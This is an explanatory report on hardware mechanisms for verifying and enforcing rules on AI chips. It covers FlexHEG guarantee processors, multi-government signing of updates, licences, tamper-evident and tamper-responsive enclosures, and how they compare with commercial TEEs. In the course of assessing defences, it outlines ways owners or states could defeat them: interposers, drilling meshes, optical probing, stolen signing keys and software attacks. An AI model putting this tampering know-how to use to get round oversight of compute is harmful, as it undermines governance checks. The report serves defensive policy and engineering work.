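Suppose five governments each hold a signing key and k is 4. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against its list of the five public keys. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each government once. The update needs four valid signatures, so no government can impose a rule alone and any two can block one. Petrie and Aarne suggest lower thresholds for minor changes, such as adjusting a limit within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of signers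 or the value of k. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) explained that a few countries could therefore start the system and admit others later without replacing the chips.

If owners use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, they can install updates when they choose, because each certificate shows which rules it covers. Enforcing rules is harder, because an owner could avoid a stricter rule by not installing the update that contains it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator require a regularly renewed licence stating the oldest firmware version it may run. The guarantee processor would stop any accelerator that lacked a valid licence or ran older firmware. Licences could arrive through a one-way connection, so a data centre cut off from the internet could receive them without sending anything out.

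An owner can ignore new rules until the current licence expires, so a three-month licence allows a delay of up to three months. Dalrymple wants authorities to be able to update the rules about every 10 minutes so that they can respond to an AI emergency. Licences would have to be about that short for each update to take effect promptly, so every data centre would depend on an uninterrupted supply of them. If licences needed the same four signatures as updates, two of the five governments could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign.

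The proposal would give each chip a permanent set of minimal rules to fall back on, so owners would know that nobody could switch off their chips completely. These rules might limit only how many accelerators can work together. But Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that because the fallback version is permanent, its makers could not repair a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

### Four routes to deployment

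Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to AI hardware.

| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the main processor, protected by a TEE | Quickest to introduce | Can prove claims but not enforce rules |
| Firmware | Code on processors the accelerator already has | Needs no new hardware and can require licences | Needs the chipmaker's help and is hard to audit |
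| Retrofit | A new network card, management module or plug-in device | Works with existing accelerators | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Integrated | New circuits on the accelerator's chip or board | Best security and access to data | Cannot protect chips already sold |

The integrated route is the slowest. Petrie and Aarne guess that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the circuits to all leading designs. They cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, according to which older chips would remain useful for advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, the two ranges give 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work. If one started in December 2026, chips with guarantee processors would displace the others between mid-2030 and late 2034. Epoch AI's analysis assumes that companies keep buying chips at a rapidly growing rate, so the transition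 would take longer if that growth slowed.

The series set 2027 as its target for large-scale deployment because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for years afterwards. The integrated route can no longer meet that date. Petrie and Aarne recommend that an outside research effort begin with a network card, automatic checks and an enclosure that reveals tampering. They estimate the cost at $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit existing hardware easily, which they call the main uncertainty.

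### Prototypes and funding

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a team was already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it spent on the AI processor. The team intended the device to give other researchers something to improve, not to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a working prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Power use is the simplest of the five data sources to collect, and collecting it does not require an interlock.

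Philanthropists funded the next stage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited teams to build and document prototypes within 12 months, taking components from early concepts and laboratory tests to demonstrations under realistic conditions. Grantees had to publish their work as open source by default, except for tamper-detection designs that publication might weaken.

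The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. Of this, $2.7 million was to come from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson.

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil, for work on security layers and on standards | $1,342,000 |
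| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

The whole round is less than half the lowest cost estimate for the roadmap that Petrie and Aarne published a few months later. It could pay for working components, but hardly for a complete system that fits the latest accelerators. In April 2026, Ansari still knew of no working prototype that could resist tampering by the chip's owner.

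## Physical protection against tampering

A guarantee processor has to work in a building owned by the company it checks. The company's engineers could cut its connection to the accelerator, feed it false readings, or copy the key that signs its receipts. The secure enclosure has to prevent such tampering or reveal it.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector afterwards that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion as it happens and immediately erases the keys or disables the device. Tamper resistance means only that the device is hard to open.

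### Verifying the past and guaranteeing the future

Tamper evidence can be enough to verify finished work. Suppose an inspector visits a data centre every six months. If an enclosure is intact, nobody has reached the signing key inside, so the inspector can rely on the receipts signed since the last visit. If somebody has opened it, all those receipts are suspect. Petrie and Aarne consider this a deterrent against a covert adversary, one that wants to cheat without getting caught.

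The inspector can check a random sample, because a company hiding a large training run would have to open many enclosures. If the company opened a share p of them, and a check reveals an opened one with probability d, then for n checks:

`chance of missing the cheating ≈ (1 − p × d)^n`

Suppose the company opened 1,000 of its 10,000 enclosures and the inspector checks 50. With perfect seals, the inspector would miss the cheating about once in 200 times. If the seals reveal only half of all openings, the inspector would miss it about once in 13 times. But if one stolen key could sign receipts for many devices, the company would need to open only one enclosure, and the inspector would miss it 99.5 percent of the time even with perfect seals.

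Enforcing a promise about future use requires tamper response, in which the enclosure disables each accelerator before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor. Otherwise, a government that had agreed to limit its training runs for five years could expel the inspectors in the second year, open every enclosure and use the accelerators freely. Seals that only reveal tampering would not deter a government that no longer cared about getting caught.

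Tamper response could also cover accelerators that inspectors never see. Baker and colleagues note that a tamper-proof chip designed to block forbidden work would block it even in an undeclared data centre. They also warn of major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the keys keeps data secret. Petrie and Aarne would also have each accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any that stopped. But an accelerator without its keys may still be able to compute, so enforcing a rule requires permanently damaging it. A voltage surge could burn out critical circuits, and engineers could add this mechanism to existing designs. Chipmakers could instead build in many one-time switches that disable the chip once they change state.

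### Seals, meshes and keys that depend on the wall

Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras, and data centres usually have cameras. Petrie and colleagues recommend research on using both to make accelerators already in service tamper-evident. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

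Tamper evidence is useful only if someone can inspect it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the documentation for a commercial security module, classifies the epoxy around the module's inner circuits as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-evident because the outer case hides it. A seal on the case provides the evidence instead.

Tamper-responsive devices often have a conductive mesh in their walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or displaces a track. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and unusual temperatures. Extreme cold can be a sign of an attack because it makes some memory chips keep their contents longer after losing power. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one sensor.

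A device can use radio to monitor the whole interior of its case. It sends a signal inside the case and records the pattern of reflections, which changes when someone inserts a probe. Moving fans also change the pattern. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adding a surface with adjustable reflections makes the method more sensitive and robust. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of the radio prototype they cite used only metal probes.

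Active sensors need a battery, since an attacker could otherwise unplug the device first. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by deriving a key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce exactly. In an enclosure, the differences could be in the mesh. Suppose a device measures its mesh at four points, rounds each reading to the nearest ten and hashes the result:

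| Condition | Readings | Rounded values | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| At manufacture | 118, 73, 152, 91 | 120, 70, 150, 90 | Correct |
| On a warmer day | 121, 72, 149, 93 | 120, 70, 150, 90 | Correct |
| After drilling | 119, 73, 128, 92 | 120, 70, 130, 90 | Wrong |

The device derives the key from the mesh each time it starts and doesn't store it, so drilling through the mesh while the power is off destroys the key without any alarm. Rounding the mesh measurements keeps the key stable on warm days and as the device ages, but coarser rounding also lets an attacker disturb the mesh more before the key changes. *PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (2025) applies the same general approach to equipment in unprotected or hostile places.

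Petrie and Aarne point out several limits. Deriving the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in about a millisecond, so a running device may need both. An attacker might also read the key from the device's wires while it is in use. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if it needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware. One employee who leaked an unencrypted copy of that firmware could make every opened accelerator usable again.

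### FIPS 140 and IBM's coprocessors

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. It has four security levels, and the physical requirements become stricter at each one. In FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version, they are roughly as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Coatings, seals or locks that show tampering |
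| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate erasure of keys, and safe behaviour at abnormal voltages and temperatures |

At level 4 of FIPS 140-2, a laboratory checks that the device detects cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving before anyone can reach the keys. The environmental tests run from −100 to 200 degrees Celsius. FIPS 140-3, which replaced FIPS 140-2 in 2019, also requires level-4 devices to resist deliberately induced faults.

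IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are cards that banks use to protect payment keys and customers' PINs. IBM developed their tamper-responding package with the materials company Gore, and CircuitNet reports that the package meets the physical requirements of level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level-4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four devices, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor.

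In the best-known attack on an older model, the IBM 4758, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys without opening the device. They did this in 2001 by misusing commands in IBM's banking software, with the help of a circuit board that cost about $1,000. The 4758 had a level-4 certificate, but this covered only the hardware and its start-up code, not the banking software. IBM fixed the flaw with a software update. A guarantee processor could fail in the same way if its rule-checking software had a flaw, however strong its enclosure was.

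Level-4 protection can also cover a whole server rather than just a card. HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a server with a level-4 certificate, and says that outsiders cannot reach its data "even with physical access and even when compelled".

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A coprocessor card gives off perhaps a few tens of watts of heat, which can escape through a sealed case, but an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, the heat still has to get out of the enclosure.

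For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio would monitor the foam's shape. For liquid-cooled machines, pipes could run through a protected opening, or a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so that no liquid would cross the wall.

Repairs are harder to accommodate, because an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. Suppose 5 percent of accelerators fail each year. An enclosure with one accelerator would probably last for years, but one with 72 would have a 97 percent chance of at least one failure in the first year, and about 13 of its accelerators would have failed after four years. The manufacturer could include spares, which Petrie and Aarne expect to work better in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where GPUs communicate through central switches, than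 in Google's grids of chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

A false alarm is expensive if it destroys the accelerator instead of only erasing its keys. If 100,000 accelerators each had one false alarm a century on average, the owner would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly 4 percent of them over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, or 5 percent if regulations required it. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce the losses but make tampering harder to detect. A saboteur could also destroy a company's accelerators just by drilling into their enclosures.

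### Chip, board, tray or rack

Whatever crosses the enclosure's boundary needs encryption, because the owner can tap or alter it outside.

| Boundary | Traffic that needs encryption | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | PCIe and NVLink | Manufacturers can add it early, and attackers need advanced tools | Little room for sensors or cooling |
| Accelerator board | PCIe and NVLink | More room for a guarantee processor | Needs a design for each type of board |
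| Server tray | Network, and NVLink to other trays | Also encloses the main processors' memory | One failure can affect several GPUs |
| Rack | Network and storage | NVLink stays inside | One breach exposes up to 72 GPUs |

A boundary around the GPU package would include its high-bandwidth memory. If the boundary surrounded only the processor chip, traffic to that memory would also need encryption, which would add much more overhead. A boundary around the tray would keep interposers away from the main processors' memory modules, which a boundary around the GPU alone would leave exposed.

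NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts all its connections, which may make it easier to use smaller physical security boundaries. But either outsiders would have to trust NVIDIA's implementation, or the guarantee processor would have to control the keys.

Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and need less adaptation to each accelerator, but they have more surface to defend. Petrie and Aarne suggest nesting enclosures, so that an attacker would have to get tools through a larger one before attacking the one around the chip.

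The boundary could even be the wall of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that hashes all traffic entering and leaving the building. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the company to reproduce the corresponding traffic in a separate, secure facility. The auditor learns only whether the traffic matches the hash. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the company might have to keep 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The team estimates that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

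This design needs neither tamper-proof accelerators nor a processor that both sides trust, but it assumes that someone physically monitors the building so that no traffic can bypass the gateway. It stops the results of a secret training run from leaving over the network, but doesn't stop the run itself. Taps inside the building could reveal more. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers using traffic both inside data centres and at their edges to prove that no unreported training took place.

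Another approach spreads the protection across the chip. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for 10,000 security blocks, each of which would independently check a licence before letting essential circuits work. Each block would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most about 0.5 percent to an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one guarantee processor, but the blocks would have no protective enclosure.

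### Enclosures in development and AMD's protected chips

At least two groups are working on enclosures for AI hardware. TamperSec says its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, according to a job notice jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. A team listed by PL Network is designing open, tamper-proof GPUs that would disable themselves if someone broke a policy. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Neither description includes test results.

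AMD announced its commercial Versal tamper-resistant devices on November 12, 2026. They combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and an FPGA, and they protect the back of the chip. The back needs protection because manufacturers usually mount modern chips face down, so removing the cooler exposes it, and infrared light can pass through the silicon to the circuits.

AMD had left this problem to its customers. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) describes a back-side attack on an older FPGA family as outside the threat model. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* describes another attack the same way, and suggests that customers at higher risk consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

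In its new Versal devices, AMD bonds a second chip full of sensors over the entire back of the main one. The device will not start if someone has removed or tampered with the second chip, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces AMD's press release. The devices also detect voltage disturbances on two supply lines at once and support the post-quantum signatures ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

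Such a device might make a good guarantee processor, since FPGAs are easier to audit than fixed circuits. It could not replace the accelerator, because its top speed of 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second is less than a fifth of an H100's, and it would not protect an accelerator beside it. Bonding a similar layer to a B200 would be difficult, because the chip's heat leaves through the back. The press release includes no results from attacks on the new protection.

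### How well enclosures resist a state

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wanted chips that could withstand tampering even by states, but were unsure how much security was achievable. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, rating the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimating one to five years of work.

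There is little public evidence to settle the question. IBM and Private Machines publish few details of their defences, and Petrie and Aarne mention only rumours of more advanced US government projects. The lack of a publicly known break is weak evidence of security, because a state that had opened one of these devices would have every reason to keep it secret. bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, about an open-source handheld device, warns against treating "the lack of a known exploit" as proof of strong security. A level-4 certificate shows that a device passed specified tests, but not how much a state would have to spend to defeat it.

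The cost per device matters more than whether a state can open a single enclosure. Suppose a state wants to remove the restrictions on 10,000 accelerators. If it spends $50 million developing a method and $1,000 on each accelerator, the total is $60 million. At $100,000 per accelerator, the total is $1.05 billion, and the state might do better to build or smuggle unrestricted chips. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

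Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim for tamper evidence, as International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards do, rather than absolute protection. Tamper evidence is a more realistic goal for checking a state that wants to remain in an agreement, but it would not stop a state that was ready to leave and keep its accelerators.

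## How commercial TEEs and the guarantee processor compare

Commercial TEEs are for customers like the hospital, who trust the machine's owner not to attack it physically, while the guarantee processor is for someone like the regulator, who cannot rely on that. Most of their other differences follow from this.

| | Commercial TEEs | Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The operator's software | The chip's owner, possibly a state, with free physical access |
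| Who and what the checker must trust | The chip vendors and the approved program | The makers of the processor and enclosure, and whoever signs updates |
| What it observes | Software at launch, then whatever the approved program records | Data entering and leaving the accelerator, and possibly its memory, instructions and power use |
| Proof or enforcement | Proof, with enforcement only if someone else holds something the owner needs | Proof, with enforcement as an option |
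| Openness to audit | Some published source code, closed chips and GPU firmware | Fully open in principle |
| Resistance to physical attack | Weak against cheap interposers on the main processor's memory | Probably strong against companies, doubtful against states |
| Effect on performance | About 1% to over a third for inference, 11 to 24% longer for training on eight GPUs | Unmeasured |
| Availability in December 2026 | On sale | Partial prototypes |

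The performance of a guarantee processor is hard to predict. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much encryption hardware an interlock would need, but Ansari points out that nobody has published the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through such a device. If full encryption proved too expensive, Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices could authenticate a secret random sample of the data blocks they exchange. If they checked one block in 100, someone who altered 500 blocks would escape notice with this probability:

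`0.99^500 ≈ 0.007`

The data would then travel unencrypted, however, and Petrie and Aarne concede that guarantees based on sampling would be much harder to make robust.

With a TEE, the regulator has to approve every program that produces evidence. A guarantee processor could monitor programs that nobody had approved, but it would not show how a company later combined their results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many smaller networks. These networks barely communicate, so a company could train each one as a separate model and stay under a compute limit. Petrie and colleagues expect that smaller networks would weaken the combined model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar training runs at once.

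Dalrymple requires that the device's owner, as well as the regulator, be able to trust it, and contrasts it in this respect with the Intel Management Engine, a closed processor built into many Intel products.

### Testing the design against known failures

Mior, RMPocalypse and similar attacks corrupted the set-up of AMD's protection because the host could configure hardware that the security processor relied on. A dedicated guarantee processor with its own memory and firmware would remove this dependence. Guarantee software in an existing TEE would still have it, and a plug-in device that reads the accelerator's memory over PCIe would depend on parts the owner can tamper with.

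A dedicated chip's start-up would still need protection. Petrie and Aarne warn of voltage attacks like the one that made AMD's security processor accept unsigned firmware. The owner could also corrupt the cluster's set-up, for example by secretly adding devices that connect groups of accelerators it had declared separate.

Side channels such as Skyfall arise because a guest shares a processor with hostile software. A guarantee processor that ran only its own firmware would remove this cause, but the owner could still measure its power use and timing from outside. In the sampling scheme, for example, the encryption circuits would have to run all the time. If they switched on only for the blocks they authenticated, an attacker could tell from such measurements which blocks were safe to alter.

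The design relies on the wall of the enclosure to prevent attacks on the memory bus. As long as the wall is intact, nobody can fit an interposer between the accelerator and its memory. Data that crosses the wall would be encrypted with AES-GCM, which mixes a different number into each message. Petrie and Aarne warn that reusing a number even once could let an attacker work out the key.

The guarantee processor would still have a freshness problem, but on a smaller scale. It might keep months of logs in storage that the owner could access, so it would need a small secure memory to detect whether someone had restored an older log. This is much easier than protecting a terabyte of constantly changing memory.

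Like commercial TEEs, the guarantee processor is vulnerable to stolen keys. Anyone who copied a device's signing key could forge a clean record for an accelerator used for forbidden work. The design also adds keys that approve updates, and someone who obtained enough of them could change the rules on every device without opening one.

The design would still need a trusted maker. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that outsiders can compare them. This would make it harder for the maker to certify a device that doesn't exist, which a dishonest TEE vendor can do today. But the maker could still keep copies of real devices' secret keys, unless the monitors could confirm that each device had generated its own key and never released it.

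An attacker who relays messages between guarantee processors would gain little, because each processor encrypts its session key for particular recipients and the attacker could not read it. Relaying could still fool a regulator outside the cluster, who might receive a genuine receipt from the wrong machine. To guard against this, the design relies on the chip registry and the inspectors who check it.

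### Four settings and what is adequate in each

Petrie and Aarne want the downsides of cheating to outweigh the gains for most actors in most circumstances, and they do not require perfect security. They consider who might cheat in four settings.

In domestic oversight, the adversary is a company that wants to break a rule without getting caught. It can involve only a limited number of trusted employees, because each one might become a whistleblower, though Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests. They judge that software backed by TEEs may be sufficient against such a company, because it would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the software. The same software is probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

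They wrote this in April 2025, before researchers published the four cheap interposers. Defeating a TEE no longer takes a major effort, and two or three employees with under $1,000 of equipment might extract a key. But if the regulator kept a list of chips and required each machine to report under its own identity, the employees would have to attack every machine they wanted to lie about, which would be much harder to hide. TEEs still look adequate for domestic rules, but only with such a list, prompt patching and occasional inspections.

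In treaty verification, the adversary is a state that wants to cheat secretly and could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. If it helped design the hardware, it could have left the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Commercial TEEs alone are not adequate against such an adversary. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security designs to fall short even after extra scrutiny, because chip companies rush products out and their customers are poorly equipped to judge security.

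A guarantee processor in a tamper-evident enclosure might be adequate if other states oversaw its production and inspected the data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for exhaustive testing. If a state slipped n compromised devices into production and the tests always recognised them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

`1 − 0.999^n`

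This is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and 95 percent for 3,000. A single compromised device would almost certainly go undetected. It could be enough to steal a model, though not to hide a large training run.

Treaty enforcement has to work even against a state that breaks the agreement openly. Such a state could assign thousands of experts to attack the devices and, once they found a flaw, repeat the attack on all its accelerators. Commercial TEEs cannot stop an owner from running other software, and seals only show that somebody broke them. Of the two, only a guarantee processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure could meet this requirement, but no existing version is adequate.

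The last setting is defending AI systems against thieves and saboteurs, where the owner wants the protection to work. Commercial TEEs are adequate against many intruders who have only software access, as long as the owner installs fixes quickly. An employee with an interposer can defeat them, so the owner also needs locked rooms and cameras. A tamper-responsive enclosure would help, but it would have to meet a high standard, because a thief may need to break into only one device to copy a model's weights, whereas a state evading a licence rule might have to modify thousands or millions.

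### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that nobody has built a complete system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, describes FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". In response to this objection, IFP proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, a small sum compared with the cost of a large data centre. The programme would aim to produce only a prototype that works in a realistic environment, which industry would then develop further.

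IFP doubts that companies will build the technology unprompted, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about one part of it, tamper-resistant hardware, which they expect companies to develop anyway to protect their model weights.

Even a finished device would not cover the chips already in use. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, supports FlexHEG as one of several safeguards but lists older hardware among the unsolved problems of the transition. Unknown parties already hold some of this hardware. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

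Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, followed by inspections and a recall of some chips to add guarantee processors. They think the census could find most chips easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in large data centres. They admit it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

The chipmakers would have to cooperate, and they have commercial reasons not to. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argued that two earlier proposals for controls built into chips could impose considerable costs on US chipmakers and make their products less competitive. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that poorly calibrated security requirements could erode trust in American chips.

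The Center for AI Safety, which quotes the slogan, replies that the Chip Security Act, a US bill it supports, does not require kill switches. It says chips could comply through a software update that measures signal delays and locates a chip to within about 50 miles. This answers the objection to location checks but barely helps the case for the guarantee processor. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill cannot be read as requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, and a processor that blocks forbidden training runs would hinder it. A version that only produced proof might fit the bill's terms.

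One country's law would not be enough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed chips that need a licence to operate. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), it says countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all the chips included the mechanism. A few companies now make nearly all these chips, so a government would have few firms to persuade, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

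Makers of the strongest existing enclosures reveal little about their defences. Aarne and Petrie argue that such secrecy would achieve little in a treaty, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway. But a published design can still hide weaknesses, and they cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle ones in two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore want rival states to design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another. This seems most necessary for the enclosure, because engineers have no equivalent of a mathematical proof that a wall is secure.

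Whoever controls the updates could abuse them. The Center for Data Innovation feared that the US government could unilaterally shut down users' computing clusters, and observed that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same. Petrie and Aarne add that a state might exploit a hidden flaw to sabotage a rival's accelerators, perhaps by introducing errors too small to notice.

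Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" in a worldwide system. Their main safeguard is requiring several major states to approve each rule. They also suggest binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips to a rule for a fixed period and can prove it. If the devices only produced proof, they argue, governments would gain no new coercive power. That is true of the device itself, but a government could order companies to supply the proof, and reliable evidence would make such orders easier to enforce.

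Dalrymple's original plan had a stronger safeguard, a permanent rule against any future update that undermined owners' privacy. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early devices, because engineers would have to define a term such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, in firmware that nobody could correct later.

Ansari objects that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the off-switch directly into the chip instead. Spreading the off-switch over many small blocks would remove the single point of failure but lose the protection of an enclosure.

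A shared design can also fail everywhere at once. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a flaw in every device, uses it to free its own accelerators from the rules, and then refuses to sign the update that would fix the flaw. Other states would still be bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. Requiring fewer signatures for security fixes would help, but it would also make it easier for a small group to pass a harmful change labelled as a fix.

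Dalrymple argues that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, citing HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. This is a serious answer to flaws in the firmware, but not in the enclosure. An extra component on every accelerator's only route to the network would also have to be very reliable to avoid adding many interruptions to training. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs already had 466, mostly from faulty hardware.

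### Using TEEs while the hardware develops

A regulator can start with commercial TEEs and adopt the guarantee processor later. Petrie and Aarne suggest using TEE-backed software in international agreements while engineers develop hardware that both sides trust more. Programmers could also write and test automatic checks of training runs inside today's TEEs, then move them to a guarantee processor that received the same information.

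Petrie and colleagues sketch an early system that combines existing confidential computing with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would protect it. If a sensor detected a break-in, the server could wipe its memory and, optionally, the start-up code it needs to run again. Using the system in ordinary data centres would reveal flaws before governments relied on it for a treaty. Experts from rival states could later review the design and check sample components against it.

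Independent measurements would make forged reports riskier. Suppose a company used stolen keys to report that 2,000 H100s were idle while it trained a model on them. At full load, those GPUs alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts, so a power meter that the company did not control would show that the report was false. If the company instead claimed to be running some other heavy computation, the regulator would need network records or an inspection to check the claim. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices log every period without power, because an owner may have to switch an accelerator off to tamper with it. Inspectors could ask the owner to explain each gap and compare the explanation with the camera footage.

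Simpler controls could start sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing two of them in parallel with FlexHEG. One is offline licensing, which uses the same kind of renewable licence that Petrie and Aarne propose for enforcing updates. The other is the fixed set, which limits the group of chips that can exchange data at high speed. Ansari suggests adapting GPUs' existing performance counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and keeping guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. The counters would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

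Petrie and colleagues would add financial investigations, ordinary espionage and rewards for whistleblowers, many of which governments could put in place before any new chip was ready. They accept that these methods might make the guarantee processor unnecessary if the main states came to trust one another enough.
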